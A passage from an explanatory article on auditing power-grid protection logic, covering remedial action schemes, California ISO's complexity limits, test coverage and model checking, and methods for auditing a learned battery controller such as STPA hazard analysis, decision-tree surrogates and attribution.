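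Finally, the reliability coordinator keeps a database of the schemes in its area. Each entry gives the owner, the reason for the scheme, the conditions that trigger it, its actions and the dates of its latest approval and evaluation. Entries need not contain detailed settings, so a neighbouring company can learn that a scheme exists and roughly what it does, but must ask the owner for the detail needed to simulate it.

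### California's limits on complexity

PRC-012-2 does not limit how complicated a scheme may be, but California ISO, which runs most of the state's transmission grid, has tried to. Neil Millar, its vice president for infrastructure and operations planning, says it uses these schemes more than any other North American grid operator of its kind (Millar 2023, in *Decision on ISO Planning Standards*). It had often chosen them over new transmission lines because they were cheaper and quicker to build, particularly to connect new wind and solar plants.

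In the final draft of its *ISO Planning Standards Remedial Action Scheme Guidelines Update* (2022), the grid operator California ISO required a remedial action scheme to be "simple and manageable". No more than six contingencies (losses of one or more pieces of equipment, such as a line or a generator) may trigger it. It may monitor no more than four elements or variables, although the combined flow on several lines can count as one. Two schemes may not monitor the same element or respond to the same contingency.

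The draft also rules out dynamic arming, in which a scheme uses the present line flows to calculate how much generation to trip. Schemes should trip a fixed set of generators instead. A single scheme may trip a battery for too much generation or for too much charging, but not for both.

Millar worries mostly about the electricity market, whose software has to allow for what each scheme would do, and less about whether people can still check the logic. Suppose the software schedules a generator at high output, which would trigger a scheme. It lowers the output to avoid this. In the next round of the calculation the trigger is gone, so the software no longer applies the scheme and raises the output again. The calculation can repeat this cycle without settling, much as the invented battery did when its readings were three seconds old. Millar also points out that features that were acceptable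 one at a time had combined into logic that was too complex to handle, which is relevant to any audit.

CalWEA, a wind industry association, objected in *Submit comment on Straw proposal* (2022). It supported simpler designs in general but warned that the rules could raise the cost of connecting new plants and delay them. It wanted more complicated schemes to be allowed as long as they were fully automatic and completely solved the reliability problem. The market software would then not need to monitor the conditions that triggered them.

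That is a reasonable answer to the market problem but a weaker one to the audit problem, because somebody has to show that a scheme completely solves the reliability problem, and this gets harder as the logic gets more complicated. California ISO kept the ban on dynamic arming. Two utilities wanted several of the guidelines to become binding standards. California ISO refused that too, because designing a scheme involves too many considerations, but Millar reports an agreement to track which new schemes depart from the guidelines. He also lists some exceptions, including a temporary one for schemes that fill in while a line is being built.

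California ISO is revising its planning standards again. Its first issue paper, *2026 ISO Planning Standards Update* (2026), reviews how much generation a scheme may trip but does not mention the limits of six contingencies and four variables. ACP-California, a clean-energy trade group, complained in California ISO's *Comments on Issue paper and July 27 meeting* (2026) that the paper gave too little detail about the changes for these schemes. The operator posted a final draft on 10 September, according to its *ISO Planning Standards Update* (2026), and its board is due to vote on 28 October 2026.

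### A table that a person can read

Whatever the reason for California's limits, they keep the logic short. Suppose each of the four variables comes down to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a line carries more than 500 MW. Four such questions have 2⁴ = 16 combinations of answers. With six contingencies, the complete behaviour of the scheme fits in

6 × 16 = 96 rows

and a reviewer who reads one row a minute finishes in just over an hour and a half. This is a truth table, which lists every combination of inputs together with the output. Each row is something that an engineer can agree or disagree with.

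The number of rows grows quickly if the rules are relaxed. If each variable has four levels instead of two, as it might with dynamic arming, there are 6 × 4⁴ = 1,536 rows. Overlap between schemes also increases the number. Two separate schemes need 192 rows in total, but if they share one contingency and one variable, a reviewer who wants to see how they act together has to consider 11 contingencies and 7 variables, or 11 × 2⁷ = 1,408 rows.

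Process plants use a more compact form, the cause-and-effect table. For a simple boiler it might look like this:

| Cause | Close fuel valve | Start purge fan | Sound alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure too high | X | | X |
| Flame lost | X | X | X |
| Water level too low | X | | X |

The operators, the safety engineer and the programmer can all check the same table. If the operators know that the fan should also start after a low-water shutdown, they can point to the empty cell. The table is less suited to logic that depends on the order of events.

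### Testing without trying every combination

Larger programs can't be tested on every combination of conditions, since just 30 yes-or-no conditions have more than a billion combinations. Aviation uses a compromise called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which the software standard DO-178C requires for programs whose failure could be catastrophic. Tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the result on its own. For four independent conditions, this takes at least five tests instead of 16.

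Suppose the RAS next to the invented battery trips a generator when the scheme is in service, the neighbouring line carries more than 500 MW, and at least one of two other lines, A and B, is open (out of service). These five tests satisfy MC/DC:

| Test | In service | Flow above 500 MW | A open | B open | Trip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
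| 3 | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| 5 | yes | no | yes | no | no |

Tests 1 and 4 differ only in whether the scheme is in service, and their results differ, so that condition affects the result. In the same way, tests 1 and 5 show that the flow affects the result, tests 1 and 3 show that line A does, and tests 2 and 3 show that line B does.

If the programmer had mistakenly written "exactly one of the lines is open" instead of "at least one", all five tests would still pass, with full MC/DC coverage. But the scheme would do nothing when both lines are open, which is probably when the grid needs it most. Checking the full table of 16 rows would have exposed the error. Full coverage doesn't show that the program is correct, because coverage only measures how thoroughly the tests exercise the program as written.

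### Model checking

A truth table also works only if the same inputs always produce the same output. Many control programs have memory, such as timers, counters and latches, so their output depends on what happened earlier. They often run on a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that repeatedly reads its inputs, runs its program and updates its outputs.

Suppose the RAS should ignore brief bad readings and trip the generator only after three consecutive readings above 500 MW. The programmer adds a counter for high readings but forgets to reset it when the flow falls. An engineer who tests the scheme with three high readings in a row sees it trip correctly, but in service, three bad readings spread over several months would also trip the generator.

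A model checker finds such mistakes by examining every state a program can reach under any sequence of inputs. The engineer supplies a precise requirement, here that the scheme never trips unless the last three readings were all high. The checker either proves the requirement for the model or returns a counterexample, such as high, low, high, high. The engineer can replay those four readings to see what went wrong.

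CERN's engineers built a tool called PLCverif that translates PLC programs into input for a model checker. They have used it to find defects in a library of standard control functions shared by many of the laboratory's systems, and in the safety program of a magnet test facility. In Finland, the research centre VTT has applied model checking to the control and protection logic of nuclear plants since 2008. Its analysts found design errors in logic that had already been reviewed in other ways, including sequences of events that would trigger a safety function unnecessarily. Some of these sequences were very unlikely, and the plant's engineers then had to judge whether a change was worth the effort.

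The method has limits. Some programs have too many states to check, even with good software that does not visit them one by one. A program with 100 yes-or-no memory cells has up to 2¹⁰⁰ states, about 10³⁰. The proof also covers only the model and the written requirements. If the real PLC receives its readings late and the model does not include the delay, the proof may not hold in the plant.

### How these audits fail

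A good review of the logic can miss a wrong number in it. Incorrect settings are a leading cause of misoperations, yet NERC does not count a change of threshold alone as a functional modification, so an owner can raise a load-shedding trigger from 1,000 to 1,100 amps without a new review. Requiring a full review of every small adjustment would discourage owners from making useful ones, but without a review, the functional test has to catch any wrong threshold, and it may not. If an engineer calculates the wrong threshold and copies it into both the relay and the test sheet, the scheme will trip at the value on the sheet and pass the test.

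Documents also become outdated. The reviewers work mostly from drawings and study summaries, and a study that was right when the owner submitted it can be wrong three years later, two years before the next evaluation. Rules about complexity become outdated too. According to Millar, California ISO had not changed its guidelines for these schemes since 2002, while the schemes grew more complicated.

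The most difficult failures involve equipment outside the boundary of the audit. NERC requires owners and planners to look for harmful interactions, such as a scheme that reconfigures the grid and so changes the fault current that other relays depend on, but they must first know about the other equipment. The database covers only remedial action schemes (RAS), and the official definition lists fourteen kinds of equipment and schemes that do not by themselves count as RAS. The invented battery, which refills the line after each trip, would probably not be in the database either, because its controller trades power all day instead of acting only on a predetermined condition. An engineer who relied on the database to review the RAS would then miss the battery.

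FERC reports that, in the proceedings on PRC-012-2, NERC and a group of grid operators told it that planners still assume in their main performance studies that all remedial action schemes operate correctly. So if the review of a scheme misses a defect, those studies will not reveal it.

### The assumptions that a learned controller breaks

All of these methods rely on a person having chosen the thresholds where the logic's output changes. One row of a truth table can cover every flow from zero to 500 MW because the program handles them all the same way, so an engineer who tests at 499 and 501 MW also knows what happens at 300 MW. Nobody chose thresholds for the invented battery's network, so correct commands at 499 and 501 MW are little evidence of how it behaves at 300 MW, or at 499 MW with a different voltage. Dividing each of the network's five inputs into 100 steps would produce a table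 of 100⁵ rows, or ten billion, and still leave the values between steps untested.

The functional test needs expected results, which for a RAS come from the design. The battery has a reward instead, which does not specify the right power for a particular set of readings. An auditor could reject a command that overloads the line, but would have no written answer to compare with a command of 37 MW.

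The analysis after each operation has a similar problem. A RAS may operate a few times a year, so its owner can investigate every case. The battery issues 86,400 commands a day, and none of them is a distinct "operation" like those of a RAS. Failures to operate are just as hard to identify, because nobody has written down when the battery should operate. The tests for single failures still partly apply, since a voltage sensor can break in either system, but the network can also give a bad command when every component is working.

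The effects of a change are also harder to contain in the network. An engineer who alters one threshold in the hand-written scheme can list the rows it affects, whereas retraining the network may alter all 449 of its parameters and therefore its response to almost any input. Whether that counts as a functional modification is a question for the approval process.

Code coverage fails most completely. The program that runs the battery's network is a short loop that repeats the same arithmetic for each unit, so one set of five readings executes every line. If the programmer wrote the ReLU as an if-statement, the same readings will normally turn some of the 64 units on and leave others off, which covers both branches. Each decision has only one condition, so the test also satisfies MC/DC. The network may have millions of different pieces, and the test has tried only one of them. An engineer could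 replace all the trained weights with random numbers and still get 100% coverage from the same test.

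## Setting the scope and requirements of an audit

Before testing a learned controller, an auditor has to decide what to test and what would count as a failure. A trained network has no design document that specifies these, so the auditor determines, in order, which version of the controller to test, what it can command, in which conditions it may act, what could go wrong, and what the controller must therefore do or avoid. The auditor states these last points as requirements precise enough to prove, test or refute.

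### Fixing the controller and its reach

The weights are only part of what produces a command. Before the readings reach the network, ordinary pre-processing code scales them, smooths them and fills gaps. At a price of €80 and a line flow of 500 MW, the toy network with two inputs charges the battery at 90 MW. If the flow sensor drops out and the pre-processing substitutes the last good reading, 440 MW, the network discharges the battery at 60 MW with the same weights. The auditor therefore records the weights, the pre-processing code, the code that limits the network's output and the software that does the arithmetic. A digital fingerprint of each file lets anyone check later that the controller in service is the one the auditor examined.

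The next step is to list what the controller can command and how fast. Each megawatt of change in the invented battery's power shifts the flow on the neighbouring line by half a megawatt, so a full reversal shifts it by 100 MW in ten seconds. The list should also include quantities that the battery changes without commanding them, such as the local voltage, and any equipment that relies on its output. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and eight partner agencies from seven countries recommend a similar inventory in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment.

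The operating domain is the stated range of conditions in which the controller may act. For the battery, it could be:

- The line would carry at most 490 MW with the battery idle, and this idle flow changes by at most 5 MW per second.
- Flow readings are at most one second old and wrong by at most 5 MW.
- Voltage and frequency are within their normal limits.
- All neighbouring lines are in service.

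The audit's findings apply only under these conditions, so someone must also specify what happens when the grid leaves them. A narrower set of conditions makes every requirement easier to meet, so the owner has a reason to prefer it. The last condition on the list would exclude the events of the 2011 blackout in the US Southwest from the first minute.

### The documents to demand

| Document | What the auditor cannot conclude without it |
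|---|---|
| Training objective | Whether training rewarded behaviour that a requirement forbids |
| Training data or simulator | Whether the network met stressed conditions in training, and whether the audit's test cases are new to it |
| Known failures | Whether the developer has already seen a fault, and whether a later version removed it |
| Sensor dependencies | Whether one broken sensor or clock can distort several readings at once |
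| Update policy | How long the findings will remain valid |

Part of an audit can still go ahead when a document is missing. For example, an auditor who has the weights can prove a limit on the network's output without knowing how it was trained. But the training documents show where problems are likely, and without them the auditor may spend most of the time examining conditions that the network handles well.

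The owner may not have these documents either, because a supplier built the controller. CISA advises owners to settle this in the contract. Suppliers should explain their products' AI features and provide a software bill of materials, which lists the software components. They should also tell the owner if they find signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, which covers much of the "known failures" row. A bill of materials for AI has the same minimum contents as one for any other software, so an owner who wants to know about the training should ask for that separately.

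### Finding the hazards

Engineers often look for danger by asking what happens when each part breaks, which misses accidents in which every part works. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) describes an aircraft simulator whose brake pedals kept breaking, though those in the real aircraft did not. The simulator left out the slight downward pitch that pilots feel as an aircraft stops, so pilots pressed the pedals longer and harder.

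The handbook's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a control problem. It has four steps:

1. List the losses that the people affected want to avoid, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who commands what and what feedback comes back.
3. Find the commands that would be unsafe, and in which circumstances.
4. Work out what could cause each of them.

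A hazard is a state of the whole system that, in the worst surrounding conditions, leads to a loss. A flow sensor failure can cause a hazard but is not one itself. For the battery, the auditor might start with three hazards: the neighbouring line carries more than 500 MW, the local voltage leaves its permitted range, or the battery's charge leaves its permitted range. Leveson and Thomas suggest grouping hazards if there are more than about seven to ten. They also warn against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard's description, because it doesn't specify the danger.

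In the third step, the auditor considers four ways in which a command can be unsafe:

| Kind of unsafe command | Example for the battery | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | It does not reduce its discharge when the line flow passes 480 MW | Line overload |
| Given wrongly | It discharges after the RAS has tripped a generator to relieve the line | Line overload |
| Too early or too late | It reduces its discharge five seconds after the flow passes 480 MW | Line overload |
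| Stopped too soon or held too long | It keeps charging at 100 MW after the voltage has fallen to its lower limit | Low voltage |

The battery receives a new command every second, so "not given" here means that the needed change does not come. A command that specifies an amount can also be too large, too small or in the wrong direction, and the handbook classifies these cases as "given wrongly".

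Each entry needs a context, because discharging is harmless most of the time. The context must be the actual state of the grid, not the controller's reading of it. Discharging is dangerous when the line carries 505 MW, even if the meter shows 470. An entry also stays on the list when a safeguard exists, since the safeguard might fail. The auditor then inverts each entry into a constraint, such as that the battery must not discharge while the line is recovering from an RAS trip.

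Leveson and Thomas call the four categories of unsafe command provably complete, but an analyst still has to think of the contexts in which a command would be unsafe.

*Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) lists several causes, including inaccurate measurements, delayed feedback, conflicting commands from another controller and disturbances outside the expected range. Two further causes, a flawed decision rule and a wrong process model (the controller's internal picture of the plant), are harder to investigate in a network. An engineer can often find both in hand-written code, but in the battery's network, any decision rule and any picture of the grid are mixed together in the same 449 numbers.

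The first three steps of STPA don't require anyone to read the controller's logic, so the method suits learned controllers. It takes the least effort before the design exists. Auditors often arrive later, but *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes benefits for systems already in service too.

### Four requirements for the battery

A constraint such as "do not overload the line" is still too vague to test. Here are four requirements for the invented battery, each of a different kind:

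| Kind | Requirement | Evidence it can receive |
|---|---|---|
| Bound on the command | For every set of readings in the operating domain, the network's output is between −100 and +100 MW | Proof about the network, or a reading of fixed code that cuts off larger values |
| Direction of response | No increase in export when the line flow exceeds 480 MW: if the measured flow rises further and the other four readings stay the same, the output does not rise | Proof for every such pair of readings, or a counterexample |
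| Sensitivity to sensor error | If the flow reading changes by up to 5 MW and the others stay the same, the output changes by at most 10 MW | Proof as above; tests can refute it but not confirm it for all readings |
| Closed-loop condition | From any permitted starting state in the operating domain, the actual line flow never exceeds 500 MW | Proof for a model of the battery and the grid, simulation, and later records from service |

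The first three requirements are about a single pass through the network. The toy network fails the bound, because at a price of €200 and a flow of 400 MW its output is 300 MW. It meets the direction requirement, since above 450 MW its output falls by 3 MW for every extra megawatt of flow. But with that slope, a sensor error of 5 MW changes the output by 15 MW, so the network fails the sensitivity requirement, which allows a change of at most 10 MW. The limit is 10 MW because that much power from the battery changes the line flow by 5 MW, so a sensor error can't cause a change in flow larger than the error itself.

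In the direction requirement, "no increase in export" could also mean that the battery's power must not be higher than it was a second ago. The network does not receive its previous command, so it could guarantee this only by commanding full charge whenever the flow exceeds 480 MW. Fixed code that remembers the last command could easily enforce this stricter version. The network can meet the version in the table by itself, but that version lets the battery export more at a flow of 490 MW if the price jumps.

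Meeting the bound and the direction requirement does not guarantee the closed-loop condition. The two hand-written rules from the earlier example, which switch the battery's target from +100 MW to zero at a measured flow of 490 MW, meet both. They kept the line within its limit when the readings were one second old and the idle flow was constant, but they can fail when the idle flow changes, which the operating domain also allows. With an idle flow of 479 MW and the battery at 20 MW, the line carries 489 MW, so the battery climbs to 40 MW. Meanwhile the idle flow rises to 484 MW, and the line carries 504 MW. A threshold of 485 MW would prevent this, because in one second the battery can add at most 10 MW to the line and the rest of the grid at most 5 MW.

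The auditor should also check that a requirement can be met. If the loss of another line added 60 MW to a flow of 490 MW, no controller could keep the flow below 500 MW, because the battery can lower it by only 10 MW per second. The requirement would then have to allow at least five seconds for recovery, and the auditor would need to find out how long the RAS waits before it trips a generator.

### Matching the depth of the audit to the controller's authority

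Some learned systems only advise people. ERCOT, for example, describes machine learning that could give its control-room operators real-time recommendations. *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of work by CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers, lists congestion management and an alarm-handling assistant among five main uses of machine learning. An audit of an advisory system should examine how often the advice is wrong and whether the operator has enough time and information to reject it.

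A warning tool with low error rates can still give mostly false warnings if the event it predicts is rare. Suppose a tool warns of an overload in 99% of the intervals that precede one and gives a false warning in 1% of the others. If one interval in a thousand precedes an overload, then 10,000 intervals produce about 10 correct warnings and 100 false ones. Operators who see ten false warnings for every correct one will probably start to ignore the warnings. CISA asks owners to compare false warnings with correct ones. It also warns that operators may rely on the AI so much that they overlook problems it fails to detect.

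A controller that adjusts equipment within fixed limits, like the battery, needs all four kinds of requirement. A good first test is to assume that the network outputs the worst permitted command every second. If no hazard results, safety depends mostly on the limits, and the audit can concentrate on them. The battery fails this test because discharging at 100 MW raises the flow on the line from 490 MW when the battery is idle to 540 MW. A fixed export cap of 20 MW would limit the flow to 500 MW whatever the network's output, but it would also remove four-fifths of the battery's discharging power.

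A controller that takes direct protective action, such as tripping a generator or closing a fuel valve, needs the deepest audit, partly because there may be no later device to correct a mistake. As in the review of an RAS, the auditor needs strong evidence of both dependability and security. CISA says AI may be too unreliable to make critical industrial decisions independently, and that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for industrial equipment.

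The possible consequences of a controller's output matter as well as its authority, because advice to switch off a major transmission line can do more damage than direct control of one fan. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026) sorts utilities' uses of AI into four levels of consequence, from low to highest. EPRI plans to combine consequence with autonomy, use case and operating context in *SAFERai.power*, a risk-assessment project for utilities. It also plans templates for the evidence that suppliers and utilities should provide. NERC and the grid operators PJM and MISO are among the project's more than 25 founding members, according to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*.

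### What the official guidance asks for and leaves open

Of the official documents, the guidance from CISA and its partners comes closest to a checklist for owners. Its first step is to consider whether an established technology would do the job. Before using AI in production, owners who still choose it should test it on separate equipment, in increasingly realistic set-ups that can include real control hardware. Once it is in service, they should log its inputs and outputs, set bounds for safe operation, and define the thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional control. They should also plan how to bypass or replace the AI when it fails.

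The main gap for an auditor is that owners have to choose the bounds and thresholds themselves. The battery's owner could adopt all of this advice and still not know whether a sensor error of 5 MW is allowed to change the command by 10 MW or by 50. The guidance is also entirely voluntary and doesn't settle how much testing is enough. It acknowledges that current international standards for AI are mostly aimed at office and business computing, and that it is an open question whether tools for explaining AI decisions are adequate for industrial equipment.

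The advice on human oversight is hard to apply to fast controllers. CISA recommends limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, and warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Nobody can approve each of the battery's 86,400 commands a day. A person could approve the operating domain each morning, or any move above 50 MW, but these offer very different protection, and the owner has to decide which one counts as a human in the loop.

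*Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) proposes a version of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI risk framework for critical infrastructure, including industrial control systems, so more specific guidance may follow.

### Requirements copied from the reward, and hazards nobody listed

The reward function can be a poor source of requirements, even though it is already precise, because what the developer chose to optimize in training may be wrong or incomplete. Leveson and Thomas warn more generally against assuming that a system's specified functions are safe and correct.

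Suppose the battery's reward subtracts €10 for every second in which the line carries more than 500 MW. At a price of €400 per MWh, a discharge of 100 MW earns about €11 per second, so overloading the line is profitable. An auditor who works from the reward might require the penalties to stay below 1% of yearly income. If the battery earns €5 million a year, it could overload the line for a full hour and still pass, because the penalties would total €36,000 (0.7%). It would fail the closed-loop condition in the first second. A requirement copied from the reward also repeats the reward's omissions. This reward has no term for voltage, so the audit would not check voltage either.

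Hazards that nobody listed are harder to catch, because no requirement refers to them and every test can pass. In STPA, if a command seems dangerous but leads to none of the listed hazards, a hazard is probably missing. For example, the battery might switch from full discharge to full charge when the price drops. With a single battery, this relieves the neighbouring line and may barely affect the voltage, so it may lead to none of the listed hazards. But the owner might run ten batteries with the same neural network, and they would all switch at once. The missing hazard is a sudden imbalance larger than the grid's reserves.

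That clue helps only after somebody has thought of the command. The battery's developers know the network best, but a control-room operator or the engineer responsible for the RAS is more likely to know what ten batteries could do to the grid. Both should help write the list of hazards before seeing the developers' test results, because those results could narrow the discussion to dangers the developers already had in mind.

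## Extracting readable rules and explanations from the controller

Once the requirements are settled, an auditor can try to extract readable rules or explanations from the network. The auditor can fit a decision tree to the network's commands, search for a short program that imitates the network, convert the network exactly into a tree, or work out which inputs and internal units affect a command. A tree or program fitted by imitation is called a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the controller. Its fidelity is how closely its commands match the controller's over a stated set of conditions.

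### Fitting a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a command. A tree for the invented battery might start with "Is the line flow above 480 MW?" If the answer is no, the next question might be "Is the price above €60?" Each path from the top question to a final command (a leaf) is one rule.

The obvious way to build a tree is to record the network's commands and fit the tree to them. This can fail once the tree is in control, because its small errors lead to conditions that the network never reached and the records don't cover. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, addressed this with a method called VIPER:

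1. The network controls a simulated plant, and the software records each state and the network's command.
2. The software draws a training set from the records, favouring states in which a wrong command would be costly.
3. A standard algorithm fits a tree to this set.
4. The tree controls the plant, and the software records what the network would have done in each state the tree reaches. The new records join the old ones, and the process returns to step 2.
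5. After a fixed number of rounds, the engineers keep the tree that performed best.

The costs in step 2 come from the network's training, which estimates how much future reward each command would bring. For the battery, a state with 495 MW on the line would count for more than one on a quiet afternoon. But if the reward leaves out voltage, the costs do too, and the tree may be least accurate where voltage is critical.

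This weighting makes the trees much smaller. For a perfect score at the video game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes (questions and leaves together), while an older method without the weighting needed 7,967. The number of rules in this table follows from the number of nodes:

| Task | Nodes | Rules | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | 2 | 200 | 200 |
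| Simplified Pong | 31 | 16 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 385 | 21 | 21 |
| Simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,879 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

At one rule a minute, a reviewer would need about six and a half hours for Atari Pong and 81 hours for the robot. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same problem with deep VIPER trees. A person can't work through such a tree unaided, even though a computer can always list the rule behind an action.

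Some of that size is avoidable. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) grows its trees step by step, so some branches can be deeper than others. It used two months of data to fit trees with 3 to 31 questions to a learned heat pump controller. Over 14 test days, the uneven trees came closer to the original controller's reward than full trees of the same size, as long as they had enough questions. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) cuts a large tree back one step at a time and measures performance after each cut, so an engineer can see how much each cut reduces performance.

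Harder tasks still produce long trees. For a group of cooperating agents with 50 input features each, *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) fitted trees with about 1,800 or 4,200 leaves per agent, depending on the permitted depth. At one minute per leaf, an auditor would need about 30 or 70 hours to read each agent's tree. The paper offers summary figures as an audit trail, such as the share of questions that concern the distance to the nearest target (18%). An auditor can learn from these figures which inputs matter in general, but not what the agent does in a given situation.

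### Searching for a short program

A program can be much shorter than a tree because it can contain formulas. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with a network that balances a pendulum upright. They first chose a template, in which the force is one number times the angle plus another number times the angular velocity. The search started with both numbers at zero. It ran the program in a simulator, compared its forces with the network's, and adjusted the numbers to reduce the difference, with a large penalty for letting the pendulum fall. The result was:

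force = −12.05 × angle − 5.87 × angular velocity

If the pendulum leans right and is moving right, the program pushes it left. An engineer can check that in a few seconds.

The search can only find programs that fit the template. The toy version of the battery's controller ignores the line flow below 450 MW and responds strongly to it above that level. A single weighted sum of price and flow can't reproduce this behavior, whatever the weights, so someone has to suspect that there is a threshold and put one in the template.

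### Converting the network exactly

*Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) avoids the guesswork by rewriting the network itself as a tree that gives the same output, as the four-row table did for the toy network. Each branch point in the tree tests whether one unit is on. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that such a tree exists for every feedforward ReLU network.

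A straightforward conversion doubles the number of branches with every unit, and *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) describes this exponential growth as a drawback of its exact method.

An algorithm can leave out the branches that no input can reach. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, study networks that choose from a short list of commands. Their algorithm adds a question about a unit only if some inputs that reach that point in the tree turn the unit on and others turn it off. For a fixed number of inputs, commands and layers, the size of the tree then grows as a power of the layer width instead of exponentially.

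That power depends on the number of inputs, so the tree can still become very large. Doubling the single layer of the battery's network from 64 to 128 units raises the maximum number of pieces from 8.3 million to 275.6 million. Chang and colleagues converted all their test controllers in under a minute, but those had only two or four inputs. The researchers intended the trees mainly for proof software, which ran up to 21 times faster on a tree than on the equivalent network.

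*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster method that builds only the branches that recorded data reach. The paper estimates that a network with 10,000 hidden units would take 3 to 30 minutes, compared with about 6 × 10⁴⁹ years for an earlier exact algorithm. The tree matches the network wherever it has branches, and the software can add more when new data arrive. But if the records contain no overload, the tree will have no branches for conditions that occur only during overload. An auditor using this method should generate the stressed cases first.

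The tests in an exact tree are also hard to read. A fitted tree usually tests one quantity at a time, but an exact tree tests the weighted mixtures that the network's units compute. Monke and colleagues use such trees mainly to calculate how much each input matters, and concede that people may find the trees too complex to understand.

An exact conversion can still be informative when the network turns out to be simple. In *Analyzing Exact Output Regions of Reinforcement Learning Policy Neural Networks*, Logemann and Veith trained a controller on a simulated medium-voltage grid to set a solar plant's active and reactive power from the voltages at ten points. The exact tree had only two regions, and nearly all the simulated data fell into one of them. In practice, the controller was two weighted sums of the voltages, one for active power and one for reactive power. In the sum for reactive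 power, the voltage at the plant's own connection point had the largest weight, much as in a standard hand-written controller. After checking what happens in the other region, an engineer could review the two formulas in minutes and install them directly.

For larger trees, Logemann and Veith map which regions are neighbours and how much their formulas differ. The controller's response may change suddenly between neighbours whose formulas differ a lot, so these are good places to test the battery's requirement on sensitivity to sensor errors.

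### Attribution and probing

Attribution methods explain a single command by estimating how much each input contributed to it, without changing the network. *The Essential Role for Explainable AI (XAI) in AI/ML* (Tirupati and Fu, 2025), a presentation from the grid operator ERCOT, cites a principle from the US standards institute NIST that an explanation should correctly reflect how the system actually makes decisions.

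Even on the toy network, where anyone can check the answer, this standard is hard to meet. At a price of €80 and a flow of 440 MW, the battery discharges at 60 MW. One family of methods measures how the output responds to a tiny change in each input. These methods give the flow a score of zero here because it has no effect on the output below 450 MW, even though 20 MW more flow would halve the discharge.

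Other methods, including the widely used SHAP, compare the input with a baseline, and the choice of baseline can reverse the result. At a price of €80 and a flow of 460 MW, the battery discharges at 30 MW. This flow lowers the command by 30 MW relative to a baseline flow of 450 MW, but raises it by 60 MW relative to a baseline of 480 MW. Both calculations are correct, so a report that gives only one can mislead.

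Researchers have also found attribution methods that barely depend on the trained network. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced an image classifier's trained weights with random ones, which should make any genuine explanation unrecognisable. Some popular methods produced almost the same picture as before. Monke and colleagues note that other researchers have criticised tests of this kind, and instead used their exact trees to calculate the correct answer. Where they knew what the explanation should be, only their own method gave it. SHAP and the other common methods gave different answers, and the gap widened in more complex cases. Monke and colleagues acknowledge that "importance" has several meanings and that a comparison can favour the one the researchers prefer.

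Asking what would have to change for the command to be different is more reliable. In the toy case at €80 and 460 MW, the battery would stop discharging if the flow rose to 470 MW. Anyone can confirm this by running the network with the new flow value. Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini, in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations*, plan to develop these "what-if" explanations for learned grid controllers. They describe explainability as an open challenge and say that current methods for generating such explanations in reinforcement learning are limited.

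To probe the network, an engineer records the outputs of the battery controller's 64 hidden units over many simulated seconds, then fits a simple formula that uses them to predict something else, such as whether the RAS is about to trip a generator. If the formula predicts accurately, the units contain that information, but the network may not use it. The engineer tests this by changing the relevant units' outputs and checking whether the command changes.

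Some questions about the battery need neither method. Under one constraint from the hazard analysis, the battery must not discharge while the line is recovering from an RAS trip. The network has no memory and receives only five readings. If those readings can be the same ten seconds after a trip as on an ordinary afternoon, the network gives the same command in both cases. It can then meet the constraint only if the battery also stays idle on such afternoons or the network gets another input.

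### Measuring fidelity

The usual measure of fidelity is the share of test cases in which the surrogate and the network give the same command. The battery's power can take any value, so an auditor would first have to set a tolerance, such as 5 MW.

Suppose a surrogate for the battery has a fidelity of 99.5%. With one command a second, that leaves

86,400 × 0.005 = 432

disagreements a day. Scattered over the day, they might be harmless. But suppose the neighbouring line is close to its limit for ten minutes a day, and all 432 fall within those 600 seconds. Fidelity in the conditions that matter is then only 28%, although the average is still 99.5%.

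A large test set drawn from ordinary operation does not solve this. The multi-agent study of 2026 measured fidelity on 20,000 cases. A random sample of that size from the battery's records would include about 139 cases from the ten critical minutes. Even if the surrogate matched the network in all of them, the true disagreement rate there could be as high as about 2% (the usual 95% bound is three divided by the number of independent cases). The auditor should therefore generate extra cases near the limits and report their results separately.

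Disagreements also differ in how much damage they do, so ranking surrogates by fidelity can put a useless one first. Bastani and colleagues constructed an example with two simple surrogates, each of which always moves in one direction. In a 300-step run, the first disagrees with the original controller at only one step, but that step is the turn that leads to the reward, so the surrogate earns nothing. The second disagrees at 299 steps and earns almost the maximum reward of 300.

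| Check | What to compare for the battery |
|---|---|
| Near limits | Commands at line flows of 480 to 500 MW, and when the battery is nearly full or nearly empty |
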